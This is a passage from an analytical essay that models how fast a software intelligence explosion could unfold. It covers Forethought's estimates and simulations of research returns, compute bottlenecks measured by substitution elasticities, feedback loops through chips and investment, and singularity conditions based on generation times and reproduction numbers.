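Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turns the range into a median and a probability distribution. It starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it five times.

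| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The step from 3 to 1.7 multiplies r by 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition to OpenAI's sixteen months. OpenAI tracked a fixed level of performance, which Forethought takes as a stand-in for a fixed scale of hardware. But the two studies also cover different years and use different methods, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to scale. The last step assumes that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, and that software will be three orders of magnitude closer to them by 2030.

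The final value is above 1 only because of the large upward adjustments. Without the doubling for capability, it would be about 0.6. The cut from 4 to 3 also looks small given Forethought's own equation, which attributes half of research input to labour and half to compute for experiments. If the two had grown equally fast in the past, freezing compute would halve r instead, and the final value would be about 0.8. Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew along with total compute, so the growth in compute never let companies run more experiments of that size.

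Forethought draws r from a distribution between 0.4 and 3.6 that gives equal weight to equal proportional changes. This puts 58% of the probability above 1, so Forethought says progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate. That probability reflects a judgement about how far off the central estimate of 1.2 might be.

### Simulating the first year

The simulation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, a far larger increase than Jones's equation was designed to describe. Compute stays fixed from then on.

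The pace of software progress jumps at once, by a factor that Forethought puts between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The evidence is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply an average factor of 10 when asked directly, and 28 when asked to estimate each source of the speed-up separately. A calculation based on AI 2027's interviews about working with less compute gives 21. Forethought also uses its own equation, with λ = 0.6 and a weight of 0.5 on labour. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of 15. Faster thinking has the larger effect because it doesn't cause duplicated work. Forethought chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements.

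After the jump, each doubling of software changes the time that the next one takes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(λα × (1/r − 1))

Here α is the weight on labour, and the median for λα is 0.3. Forethought's r also includes α (r = λα/β), because only labour grows in this scenario.

The value of r also falls by the same amount with every doubling, and reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve on fixed hardware. Forethought estimates that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researchers in training efficiency. The estimate adds the efficiency gap between AI training and human learning to the possible gains beyond human learning. Forethought assumes that training the AI takes 10^28 operations, and one estimate for a lifetime of human learning is about 10^24, so the gap is four orders of magnitude, give or take two. The further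 gains come from a list of improvements such as more data (10 to 100,000 times), better data (3 to 300 times) and direct communication between copies (3 to 10 times). Multiplied together, all the improvements on the list give 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought lowers the top of that range to 10 because some of them may overlap.

These gains would be far larger than any on record. The largest that Forethought cites is a hundredfold gain over three years in training a model to match GPT-2. Effective training compute has grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats the distance to the limit as 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

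A run with median values starts with software that recently doubled every three months. A doubling here means an improvement as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers, so it takes less time than the six months Eth and Davidson give for a doubling of efficiency. An eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to 11.4 days. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so one year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings at the recent pace. The limit is 11 years of overall progress away, or 88 doublings, and r falls from 1.2 by 0.0136 with each doubling.

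| Years of overall progress made | Months since full automation | Software doubling time, in days | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.4 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 9.2 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 8.6 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 13.8 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 26.8 | 0.65 |

The first year brings about 4.4 years of progress. Software progress peaks after nearly five months at almost 11 times its recent pace, then slows because r has dropped below 1. Most of the gain comes from the initial jump, since a constant eightfold speed-up would have produced 4.0 years of progress in the same time. Although r starts above 1, self-sustaining acceleration adds only about five months of progress.

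Much of that result comes from the rule for how r declines. If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take 3.4% less time than the one before, and software would make all 11 years of progress and reach the limit in ten and a half months. Forethought says the rule "could easily be very wrong in either direction" and that returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. Returns might equally collapse early if later improvements require huge experiments. With the other inputs at their central values, I'm therefore more concerned about how r declines than about whether it starts at 1.1 or 1.3.

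The next table changes one input at a time to the ends of Forethought's ranges.

| Input changed | First-year progress at low value | First-year progress at high value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 or 32) | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Starting r (0.4 or 3.6) | 1.0 years | 11 years |
| Distance to the limit (6 or 16 years) | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| λα (0.15 or 0.6) | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

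At r = 3.6, the run reaches the limit after about eight months. Forethought considers the distance to the limit the most uncertain input. This distance has little effect in the first year when r starts at 1.2, but at high values of r it determines where progress stops.

Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from all four ranges.

| Overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
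|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, the first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came three years after that. Forethought calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advises taking at most one significant figure seriously. It is most confident that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

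A variant includes the training time for each new model. Training then has to get faster along with everything else, which uses up some of the software gains. This changes the probabilities by at most about two percentage points.

### Better researchers and more researchers

All of the historical data come from fields that grew by adding people about as able as those already there. Nobody has observed a field whose researchers all became smarter every few weeks. Ho and Whitfill argue that most models of an intelligence explosion describe AI systems becoming more numerous, while most people who talk about one mean that AI gets smarter. They found almost no data on whether being twice as smart is worth as much as having twice as many researchers. Estimates of r could therefore be too low or too high. Intelligence might be worth far more than numbers, which would raise r. But if the models measured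 progress by intelligence instead of efficiency, past progress would probably look slower, which would lower r.

Eth and Davidson reply by defining progress so that a gain in capability counts as one doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's research output as doubling the number of copies would. This makes the equations consistent, but applying them requires an estimate of how many doublings in copies a capability gain is worth. Forethought's first adjustment provides one. Small machine learning experiments suggest that using a doubling of training efficiency to build a better model is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, and Forethought uses 2. The human studies compare people within the ordinary range of ability, so they offer little guidance on researchers well above it.

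Forethought also offers an estimate that avoids the exchange rate by counting only reductions in the cost of running AI. It starts from 1.4, lowers this to about 1 because training gains only partly reduce running costs, and then raises it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as training a small model to imitate a large one. Forethought concludes that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without gains in capability. However, this estimate omits the three adjustments that lowered the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. Reducing it by the same proportion would leave r between 0.3 and 0.6. On Forethought's figures, then, acceleration after full automation depends on automated researchers becoming more capable, which is the part of the estimate with the least evidence.

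*TasteVal* (2026) provides an early measurement of quality. It compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, meaning judgement about experiments, and expresses the result as a compute multiplier. Since GPT-5.2, this multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Such data could eventually replace the guess of 2, at least for the parts of taste that a test can measure, but they can't show whether the trend continues once AI systems surpass the experts in the comparison.

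### The years before full automation

Starting a model at full automation amounts to using a threshold returns function, in which research becomes eight times as fast on the day AI can do everything. In reality, much of the speed-up should come earlier. If AI has already made research four times as fast by then, full automation only doubles the pace.

Forethought acknowledges that the earlier speed-up may also have used up many of the easier improvements. If full automation makes progress 30 times as fast, the systems before it may already have made progress 10 times as fast. Software would then be closer to its limits and r would be lower, so the main simulation would overstate the explosion. Forethought's final adjustment to r allows for some of this, but it assumes software keeps improving at its historical rate until 2030.

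Forethought's "gradual boost" variant starts with today's AI. AI initially speeds up software progress by 10%, and this boost grows linearly to its full value over five years. Because the run begins earlier, Forethought raises the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to the limit to 14 years. The probability of at least three years of progress within one year is almost unchanged at 59%, but the probability of at least ten years rises from 18% to 32%.

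This higher probability is the opposite of what one would expect from using up the easy improvements early, and Forethought suspects that its choice of inputs is the cause. The arithmetic supports this: by the time software in the variant is 11 years from its limit, r has fallen from 1.7 to 1.34, compared with 1.2 at the same distance in the main simulation. So the result isn't good evidence that a gradual approach makes the explosion larger.

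In this variant, the boost grows because training compute grows on a fixed five-year schedule. Faster software progress in the second year does not make the third year's boost arrive sooner. AI's help therefore arrives gradually but does not speed up automation itself, and the date of full automation is taken as given.

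## Limits set by experiments, computing power and investment

An automated researcher might think of a better training method in minutes, but testing it requires training a model with it. That takes compute, which extra researchers don't supply. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers considered a scenario with abundant AI labour, and most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint.

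How much a fixed supply of compute limits research depends on whether reasoning can replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough compute for 100 experiments a month, then increases its staff to 1,000 without buying more compute. If reasoning can replace experiments, and a researcher contributes as much in a month as one experiment, monthly output rises from 200 units to 1,100, or 5.5 times. If every idea needs an experiment to test it, the 1,000 researchers still get only 100 results a month, so output doesn't rise.

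Most research probably lies between these extremes. The table shows the factor by which research output rises for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. It assumes that 1% more of either input initially raises output by 0.5%.

| σ between labour and experiment compute | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
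| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The differences grow from modest with ten times as many researchers to very large with a thousand times as many. They are smaller still in the range economists usually observe, where doubling the number of researchers raises output by 41% at σ = 1 and by 33% at σ = 0.5.

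The value of σ also determines whether acceleration gets easier or harder to sustain as AI labour grows. At r = 1.2, acceleration requires a 1% rise in AI labour to raise research input by at least 0.83%. With σ = 2, a 1% rise in labour initially raises research input by 0.5%, and this effect grows to 0.83% when there is 25 times as much labour. With σ = 0.5, the effect also starts at 0.5%, but it falls further below the threshold as labour grows, to 0.09% at ten times the labour and 0.01% at a hundred times.

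When σ is exactly 1, the effect stays constant, and the condition is r × (labour's weight in research) > 1. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of two thirds, so only the remaining third, labour, responds to extra AI researchers. Multiplying by that third reduces their estimate of r for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.32. Their higher estimates, based on published papers, also fall below 1.

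### What four companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies' choices. Their data run through 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each observation is one company in one year. The regressions use 27 observations, although the listed periods add up to 25.

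The method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that wants a given amount of research for the least money will respond by using more compute per researcher, and the size of the response shows how easily it can replace one with the other:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If the relative wage doubles, σ is 0 for a company that keeps the same compute per researcher and 1 for a company that doubles it. Whitfill and Wu compare each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher when the relative wage doubles, and acceleration depends only on whether r is above 1.

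Their other version measures experiments by their size relative to the company's largest training run. A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so experiments may have to grow along with the models. The relevant input is then

number of near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

where x is a constant that rises if researchers can learn from smaller runs. If results carry over from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000.

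This reverses the price trend. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at 1% of that run's size costs ten times as much as before. Companies kept paying for such experiments as they became more expensive relative to staff, which suggests that staff can't replace them. In this version the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this one is not statistically different from zero.

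With σ near zero and compute fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments limits research input, however many AI researchers a company runs. Better software doesn't raise that number, because it makes the experiments and the largest training run more powerful in the same proportion. Research input therefore stays constant while ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate of A falls. Whitfill and Wu conclude that for any σ below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. They consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

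### How far the data can decide

Whitfill and Wu had no measurements of research compute over time, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

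The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute also changes what the regression for near-frontier experiments measures. Because the regression controls for training compute, only staff numbers can vary on the left-hand side. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that staff numbers hardly varied with relative wages at a given level of training compute. That could be because researchers and experiments must be used together, or because companies hired according to how much money they had raised.

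The high estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. A value of 1 separates substitutes from complements, and 0.89 is about one standard error below it, so the estimate with different prices doesn't establish which side of 1 the true value is on. Whitfill and Wu nonetheless describe their robustness results as qualitatively similar.

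Both versions rely on data from a decade in which compute got cheaper, wages rose and models grew at the same time. Companies may have bought more compute because they discovered that larger models work better, not because its price fell. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate if the raw amount of compute were what mattered. The estimate changed a great deal, which counts against the high estimate, though errors in measuring training compute could have caused part of the change because the same figures appear on both sides of the equation.

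The history of AI makes strong complementarity between labour and the raw amount of compute hard to believe. According to a reply to Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour grew by three or four. If the two had started in balance with σ = 0.5, compute would now be so plentiful relative to labour that 1% more of it would raise output by only about 0.0001%, and companies would have no reason to buy more.

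This objection doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less. But the estimate near zero also has a problem. If the number of experiments was constant from 2014 to 2024 and researchers couldn't make up for the lack of growth, research input didn't grow over that decade, and algorithmic progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Ho and Whitfill call the evidence weak but plausibly consistent with a constant rate of progress. A constant rate would mean that researchers either substituted for experiments to some extent or learned to get more from small ones.

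### Smaller and better experiments

Davidson accepts that compute could eventually stop an explosion but expects a large speed-up first. Economists' estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, imply that unlimited AI labour would make software progress between 2 and 100 times as fast. An estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing implies a limit of about 6 times. Davidson finds any limit below 10 implausible because AI researchers can replace a large experiment with a small one, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent. Automated researchers could also design experiments better, stop failing experiments early and make every part of the software more efficient. Some improvements, such as better programs around a model, may need little compute for experiments.

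Manufacturing data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in their skill or speed. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times.

For these reasons, Davidson expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1, which implies a limit of at least 32. But the limit also depends on the weight given to compute, which Davidson sets at one half and treats as less important than σ. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds, the limit at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6, below the level that Davidson considers implausible. Economists find higher values of σ over longer periods because firms have time to reorganise around the input they have most of, and a company with very fast AI researchers might reorganise within days or weeks. This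 supports a higher σ but doesn't determine how much weight compute should have.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue for a large speed-up by imagining a company with as much compute as today's leading laboratories but fewer researchers and much less time to think. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress than those laboratories should expect a company with a vast number of fast automated researchers to make far more.

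The comparison is weaker than it seems because bottlenecks aren't symmetrical. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, a company with a tenth of the researchers produces 18% as much, while a company with ten times as many produces only 1.8 times as much. Losing researchers could therefore slow today's companies a lot even if adding them would help little, provided these companies are near the point where compute becomes the scarce input. Davidson regards a similar thought experiment as probably the best argument against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments, since even a slow workforce could use abundant compute to search automatically through many designs. This suggests that the inputs can replace each other to some extent, though it is better evidence that compute can replace labour than that labour can replace compute.

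Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Eth and Davidson note that algorithmic improvements have made experiments more efficient in the past. When efficiency doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. If those experiments remain informative, both inputs grow together, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1 whatever the value of σ. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, the number of informative experiments stays the same.

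A one-time improvement in learning from small runs raises the limit but does not remove it. Suppose σ is zero and automated researchers find a way to learn as much from experiments a hundred times smaller. They can then run a hundred times as many, which makes progress ten times as fast if λ = 0.5. Progress then slows again as ideas get harder to find. For acceleration to continue at r = 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency would have to let researchers learn as much from experiments about 1.8 times smaller.

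The company could instead stop building the largest model it can. The discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* considers a target of about 10^25 operations of training compute, which would let automated researchers run many experiments at close to full scale. The company would give up perhaps three orders of magnitude of training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If its software improved much faster than software does today, it could make up that loss fairly soon.

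A substantial speed-up after full automation therefore seems likely even if experiments are a serious bottleneck, because it requires only a limited improvement in how companies use them. Sustained acceleration is less certain because it requires those improvements to continue. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in less than a year. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to test whether results from small runs carry over to large ones, which would be directly relevant to that estimate.

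### When compute keeps growing

So far the amount of compute has been fixed, but companies would probably go on buying more. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, estimates how much automation would speed up progress in that case if the software loop were too weak to sustain itself. One reason for a speed-up is that the research workforce would grow with compute instead of with hiring. The other is that every software improvement would help to produce further improvements, which multiplies progress by

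1 ÷ (1 − r × labour's weight)

With r = 1.2 and a weight of one half for labour, a 1% gain leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of 2.5%. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third, the total is 1.67%. Davidson's quick best guess is that, with both effects combined, software progress would be 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growing compute for the other half, overall progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

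These figures assume that compute keeps growing at a constant exponential rate, which requires continued investment. They also assume that the company doesn't use all its new hardware for a larger training run, which would leave it unable to run more near-frontier experiments than before.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, whose 2026 work on bottlenecks was discussed earlier, add hardware and investment to the model with what they call an innovation network, in which progress in one research sector can help others. Better AI software supplies more researchers for chip design, and better chips let a software company run more AI researchers and more experiments. Better software and better chips can both raise economic output, and higher output pays for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues build on this model and analyze each feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it.

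Suppose each sector follows Jones's equation. Let e_ij be the percentage by which research input in sector i rises when technology j improves by 1%, and let r_i be the returns to research in sector i. Their product is

m_ij = r_i × e_ij

which is the percentage by which technology i eventually improves when technology j improves by 1%. Written out for every pair of sectors, these numbers form a matrix, M. With constant elasticities, growth is explosive if

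largest eigenvalue of M > 1

The largest eigenvalue is the factor by which a combined gain across all the technologies is multiplied each time it passes through the network. If it is above 1, the gain grows with each pass. No single sector has to sustain its own growth, because a gain in software can lead to better chips or more investment, which can in turn improve software. The condition for AI software alone is the special case with one sector.

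A rough calibration shows how much the other loops could add. Take r = 1 for software and a weight of one third for AI labour, so the software loop alone has a strength of only 0.33. Assume that companies invest a fixed share of economic output in compute, and that better chips and higher spending both raise the amount of compute available for research. Let q be the returns to chip research multiplied by the share of chip research input that AI supplies. Let ε be the percentage by which output rises when effective compute, meaning hardware multiplied by software efficiency, rises by 1%. The eigenvalue is then above 1 if

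q + ε > 0.4

The table uses returns of about 5, which Eth and Davidson cite for graphics chips, and also half that figure, in case 5 is too high.

| AI's share of chip research input | ε needed if chip returns are 5 | ε needed if chip returns are 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 8% | 0 | 0.20 |

Without any help for chip research, ε is far below the 0.4 that the investment loop would require. In a competitive economy, ε equals the share of income that compute earns, so at 0.4 the owners of compute would receive 40% of all income. But AI companies' revenue can grow much faster than total economic output, so the loop may be stronger while they keep reinvesting that revenue and finding new customers.

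Chip research lowers the requirement quickly because its estimated returns are high. With returns of 5, an 8% contribution from AI is enough to meet the requirement even if output never responds. But chip progress has also required increasingly expensive factories and equipment, so an estimate that credits all of the progress to researchers exaggerates what additional AI researchers could achieve. The elasticities may also fall. If AI speeds up chip design but not manufacturing, factories become the bottleneck and AI's effective share of chip research shrinks.

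Cunningham and colleagues give another reason why AI progress might not lead to much more investment. AI systems could become much better at the narrow task of improving algorithms without becoming much better at the broad range of work that customers pay for. Software progress would then accelerate, but output and the money available for compute would hardly change.

Even when the network meets the condition, its hardware and investment loops are slower than the software loop. A company can copy a better algorithm to all its machines almost immediately, but a better chip helps only after it has been manufactured and installed, and revenue helps only after customers have paid. Investors can shorten the wait by paying for compute in advance, as long as they expect the revenue to follow. Even then, new purchases change the total slowly. If a company normally adds a quarter to its compute each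 year and a rise in revenue lets it buy 10% more, its total compute grows by 27.5% in the first year instead of 25%. Power supplies and available capital may limit growth further, so software could improve many times while the hardware it runs on changes little.

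## Time lags and the form of explosive growth

Some software improvements also take time to speed up research. A better training method doesn't help a company's AI researchers until the company has trained a new model with it. Jones's equation ignores this delay, because a rise in A increases research input at the same instant. Ord shows that the delay determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date. A less obvious assumption, that the speed of progress depends on a power of A, also determines this.

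### A test for a singularity

Suppose the speed of progress depends only on the level that AI has reached, so that dA/dt = f(A). Gaining a small amount dA then takes a time of dA ÷ f(A), and adding up all these times gives the date at which A reaches infinity:

t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), taken from the starting level A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is always positive and the integral is finite, the equation has a finite-time singularity at t*. If the integral is infinite, A stays finite at all times.

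With full automation, r = 1.2 and β = 1, Jones's equation makes growth proportional to A^1.2, and the integral is 5 ÷ A₀^0.2 (times a constant). The integral is finite for any exponent above 1, so in power-law equations all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity.

Growth proportional to A × log A also outgrows every exponential, because its growth rate is proportional to log A, which keeps rising. But A never becomes infinite in finite time, because the time needed to reach level A is proportional to log(log A) minus its starting value, which has no upper limit. When growth is proportional to A^1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With A × log A, the doubling times eventually shrink only like 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, and these add up without limit.

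Such an equation could describe AI research if each AI researcher learned a little from all the others. With A researchers, each contributing in proportion to log A, total progress is proportional to A × log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But without a delay, only a narrow range of equations lies between exponential growth and a singularity. Replacing log A with (log A)^1.01 is enough to produce a singularity, and Ord concedes that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of this range.

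The test also partly addresses the complaint that intelligence has no natural scale, because if A reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Measures with a built-in limit can still mislead. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system's reliability reaches 100%. The time horizon is similar. An AI system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of tasks METR tests, but it might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity.

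### Generation time

The generation time is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system it helps build. If it is fixed at six months, ten generations take five years, however much each system improves on the last.

Suppose each six-month generation adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. A then rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million in the first two and a half years. After five years it has 209 digits but is still finite. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A² with time measured in generations, A reaches infinity after six months, when it has only doubled in the version with generations.

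If each generation takes 20% less time than the last, the times are 6, 4.8, 3.84 months and so on, and infinitely many generations take a total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 30 months. Progress would reach infinity in that time even if each generation added only the same amount to A.

Ord proves that growth in generations has a singularity only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even enormous gains can't produce a singularity if generation times shrink too slowly. If the nth generation takes 6 ÷ n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the first hundred generations take 31 months, and the total grows without limit. In Yudkowsky's equation, the chip engineers' progress reaches infinity in finite time because each design cycle takes half as long as the one before.

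Shrinking doubling times are therefore not a sign of an approaching singularity. The average doubling time falls towards zero even in the example with fixed six-month generations, which never reaches a singularity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and later reinforcement learning.

### What a generation consists of

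Before a new model can contribute to research, a company has to run experiments to find improvements, train the model, test it and deploy it. Suppose experiments take two months, training takes three, and testing and deployment together take one. If AI makes experiments and training ten times as fast but testing and deployment still take a month, a new model takes 1.5 months instead of six, so the whole process is only four times as fast.

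Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. When training efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. On Forethought's median estimate, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, as in the r = 1.2 example. Using one more doubling to halve the training time raises that to six, which delays the singularity in the example by about 20%, from 46 months to 55.

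Forethought also built a rough spreadsheet model, in which the delays are much longer. The table shows the number of months from full automation until software reaches infinity.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Training takes 30 days at the start | Training takes 100 days at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two results differ because the spreadsheet starts with software progress already about ten times as fast as today while training still takes months. The 20% estimate assumes that companies have shortened training along the way. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle if full automation comes suddenly. Even the spreadsheet may be too optimistic. It treats training as continuous, so each improvement reaches the AI with no minimum wait for a finished model, and software can therefore still reach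 infinity.

Adding researchers can't shorten steps that must be done in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests. AI experiments and training runs likewise include computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes faster chips or another technical advance.

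Trammell models this as a ceiling on how much research effort is useful at once. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research input, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the level of technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating. Hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling rises.

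Some improvements require no new training. A company can change the program around a model in seconds, whereas developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because an agent that keeps redesigning the program around itself still runs on the same model.

He considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. He expects progress to accelerate while generations get shorter, then settle into very fast exponential growth once they stop getting shorter, and later level off as AI approaches the limits of its hardware, algorithms or training data.

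Suppose each generation doubles A and takes 20% less time than the last, but no generation can take less than a month. The minimum takes effect after nine generations, at 26 months. A then doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year. At 30 months, when A would have reached infinity without the minimum, it is about 8,000 times its starting level. Ord's argument for a minimum is persuasive, but he doesn't estimate how long it is, and a minimum of a week would allow 52 doublings a year. Progress can also be dangerously fast without accelerating. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of human-only progress every year.

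### The reproduction number

Suppose a lucky discovery puts an AI company slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Better AI then speeds up its research, but the company also reaches harder problems sooner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* works out whether the lead grows or shrinks. Its model makes the pace of progress depend on three factors:

pace = baseline productivity × ease of further progress × boost from AI one delay ago

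The delay, τ, is the time between an improvement in AI and its effect on research. The lead grows if the reproduction number is above 1:

reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in AI could raise research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment. σ, which is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which productivity falls because the remaining problems are harder. If a is 1.5, χ is 0.8 and σ is 1, the reproduction number is 1.2. In Jones's equation with full automation, χa equals λ and σ equals β, so the reproduction number is r.

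The delay doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1, but it limits how fast a lead can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and the delay is six months, a lead can grow by at most 20% every six months, so it takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research the company does.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds a matching limit for AI progress as a whole. Without a delay, one of its examples, which uses Chan and colleagues' averages for λ and β, reaches infinity in 16.65 months. With any fixed delay, however short, growth no longer reaches infinity in finite time. It is still faster than exponential, because the logarithm of A eventually grows r-fold with each delay. At r = 1.2 and a six-month delay, software that had doubled 100 times would have doubled about 120 times six months later.

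More staff or money can produce fast growth, so fast growth alone doesn't show that the reproduction number is above 1. If a company doubles its baseline productivity, its AI improves twice as fast, but its research problems also get harder twice as fast, so the ratio between the two effects stays the same.

A number above 1 also doesn't have to produce visible acceleration. At 1.1, with β = 1, a six-month delay and software efficiency doubling every six months, a lead would take about nine years to double. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell an accelerating series from a steady one. If each improvement adds 10% and the growth rate rises as in the r = 1.2 example, their formula gives about 45 improvements for a 5% chance of either kind of error. Those amount to six doublings and take more than two years in that example. Real observers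 would need longer, since the formula assumes an observer who knows the starting rate and sees every improvement.

The number can also be above 1 for an industry even when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose a 1% gain at either of two companies leads to a further 0.7% at that company and 0.4% at the other, because ideas and tools spread. If both gain 1%, each gets a further 1.1%. A measurement inside one company would not include the gains that spread between them.

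*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* illustrates the model with scenarios that use a six-month delay. In these scenarios, AGI is halfway to the limit of current methods, and superintelligence (AI far beyond AGI) is 80% of the way there. The starting and peak values below follow from the model's formula for the reproduction number.

| Strength of feedback, a | Reproduction number at start | Peak | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
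|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

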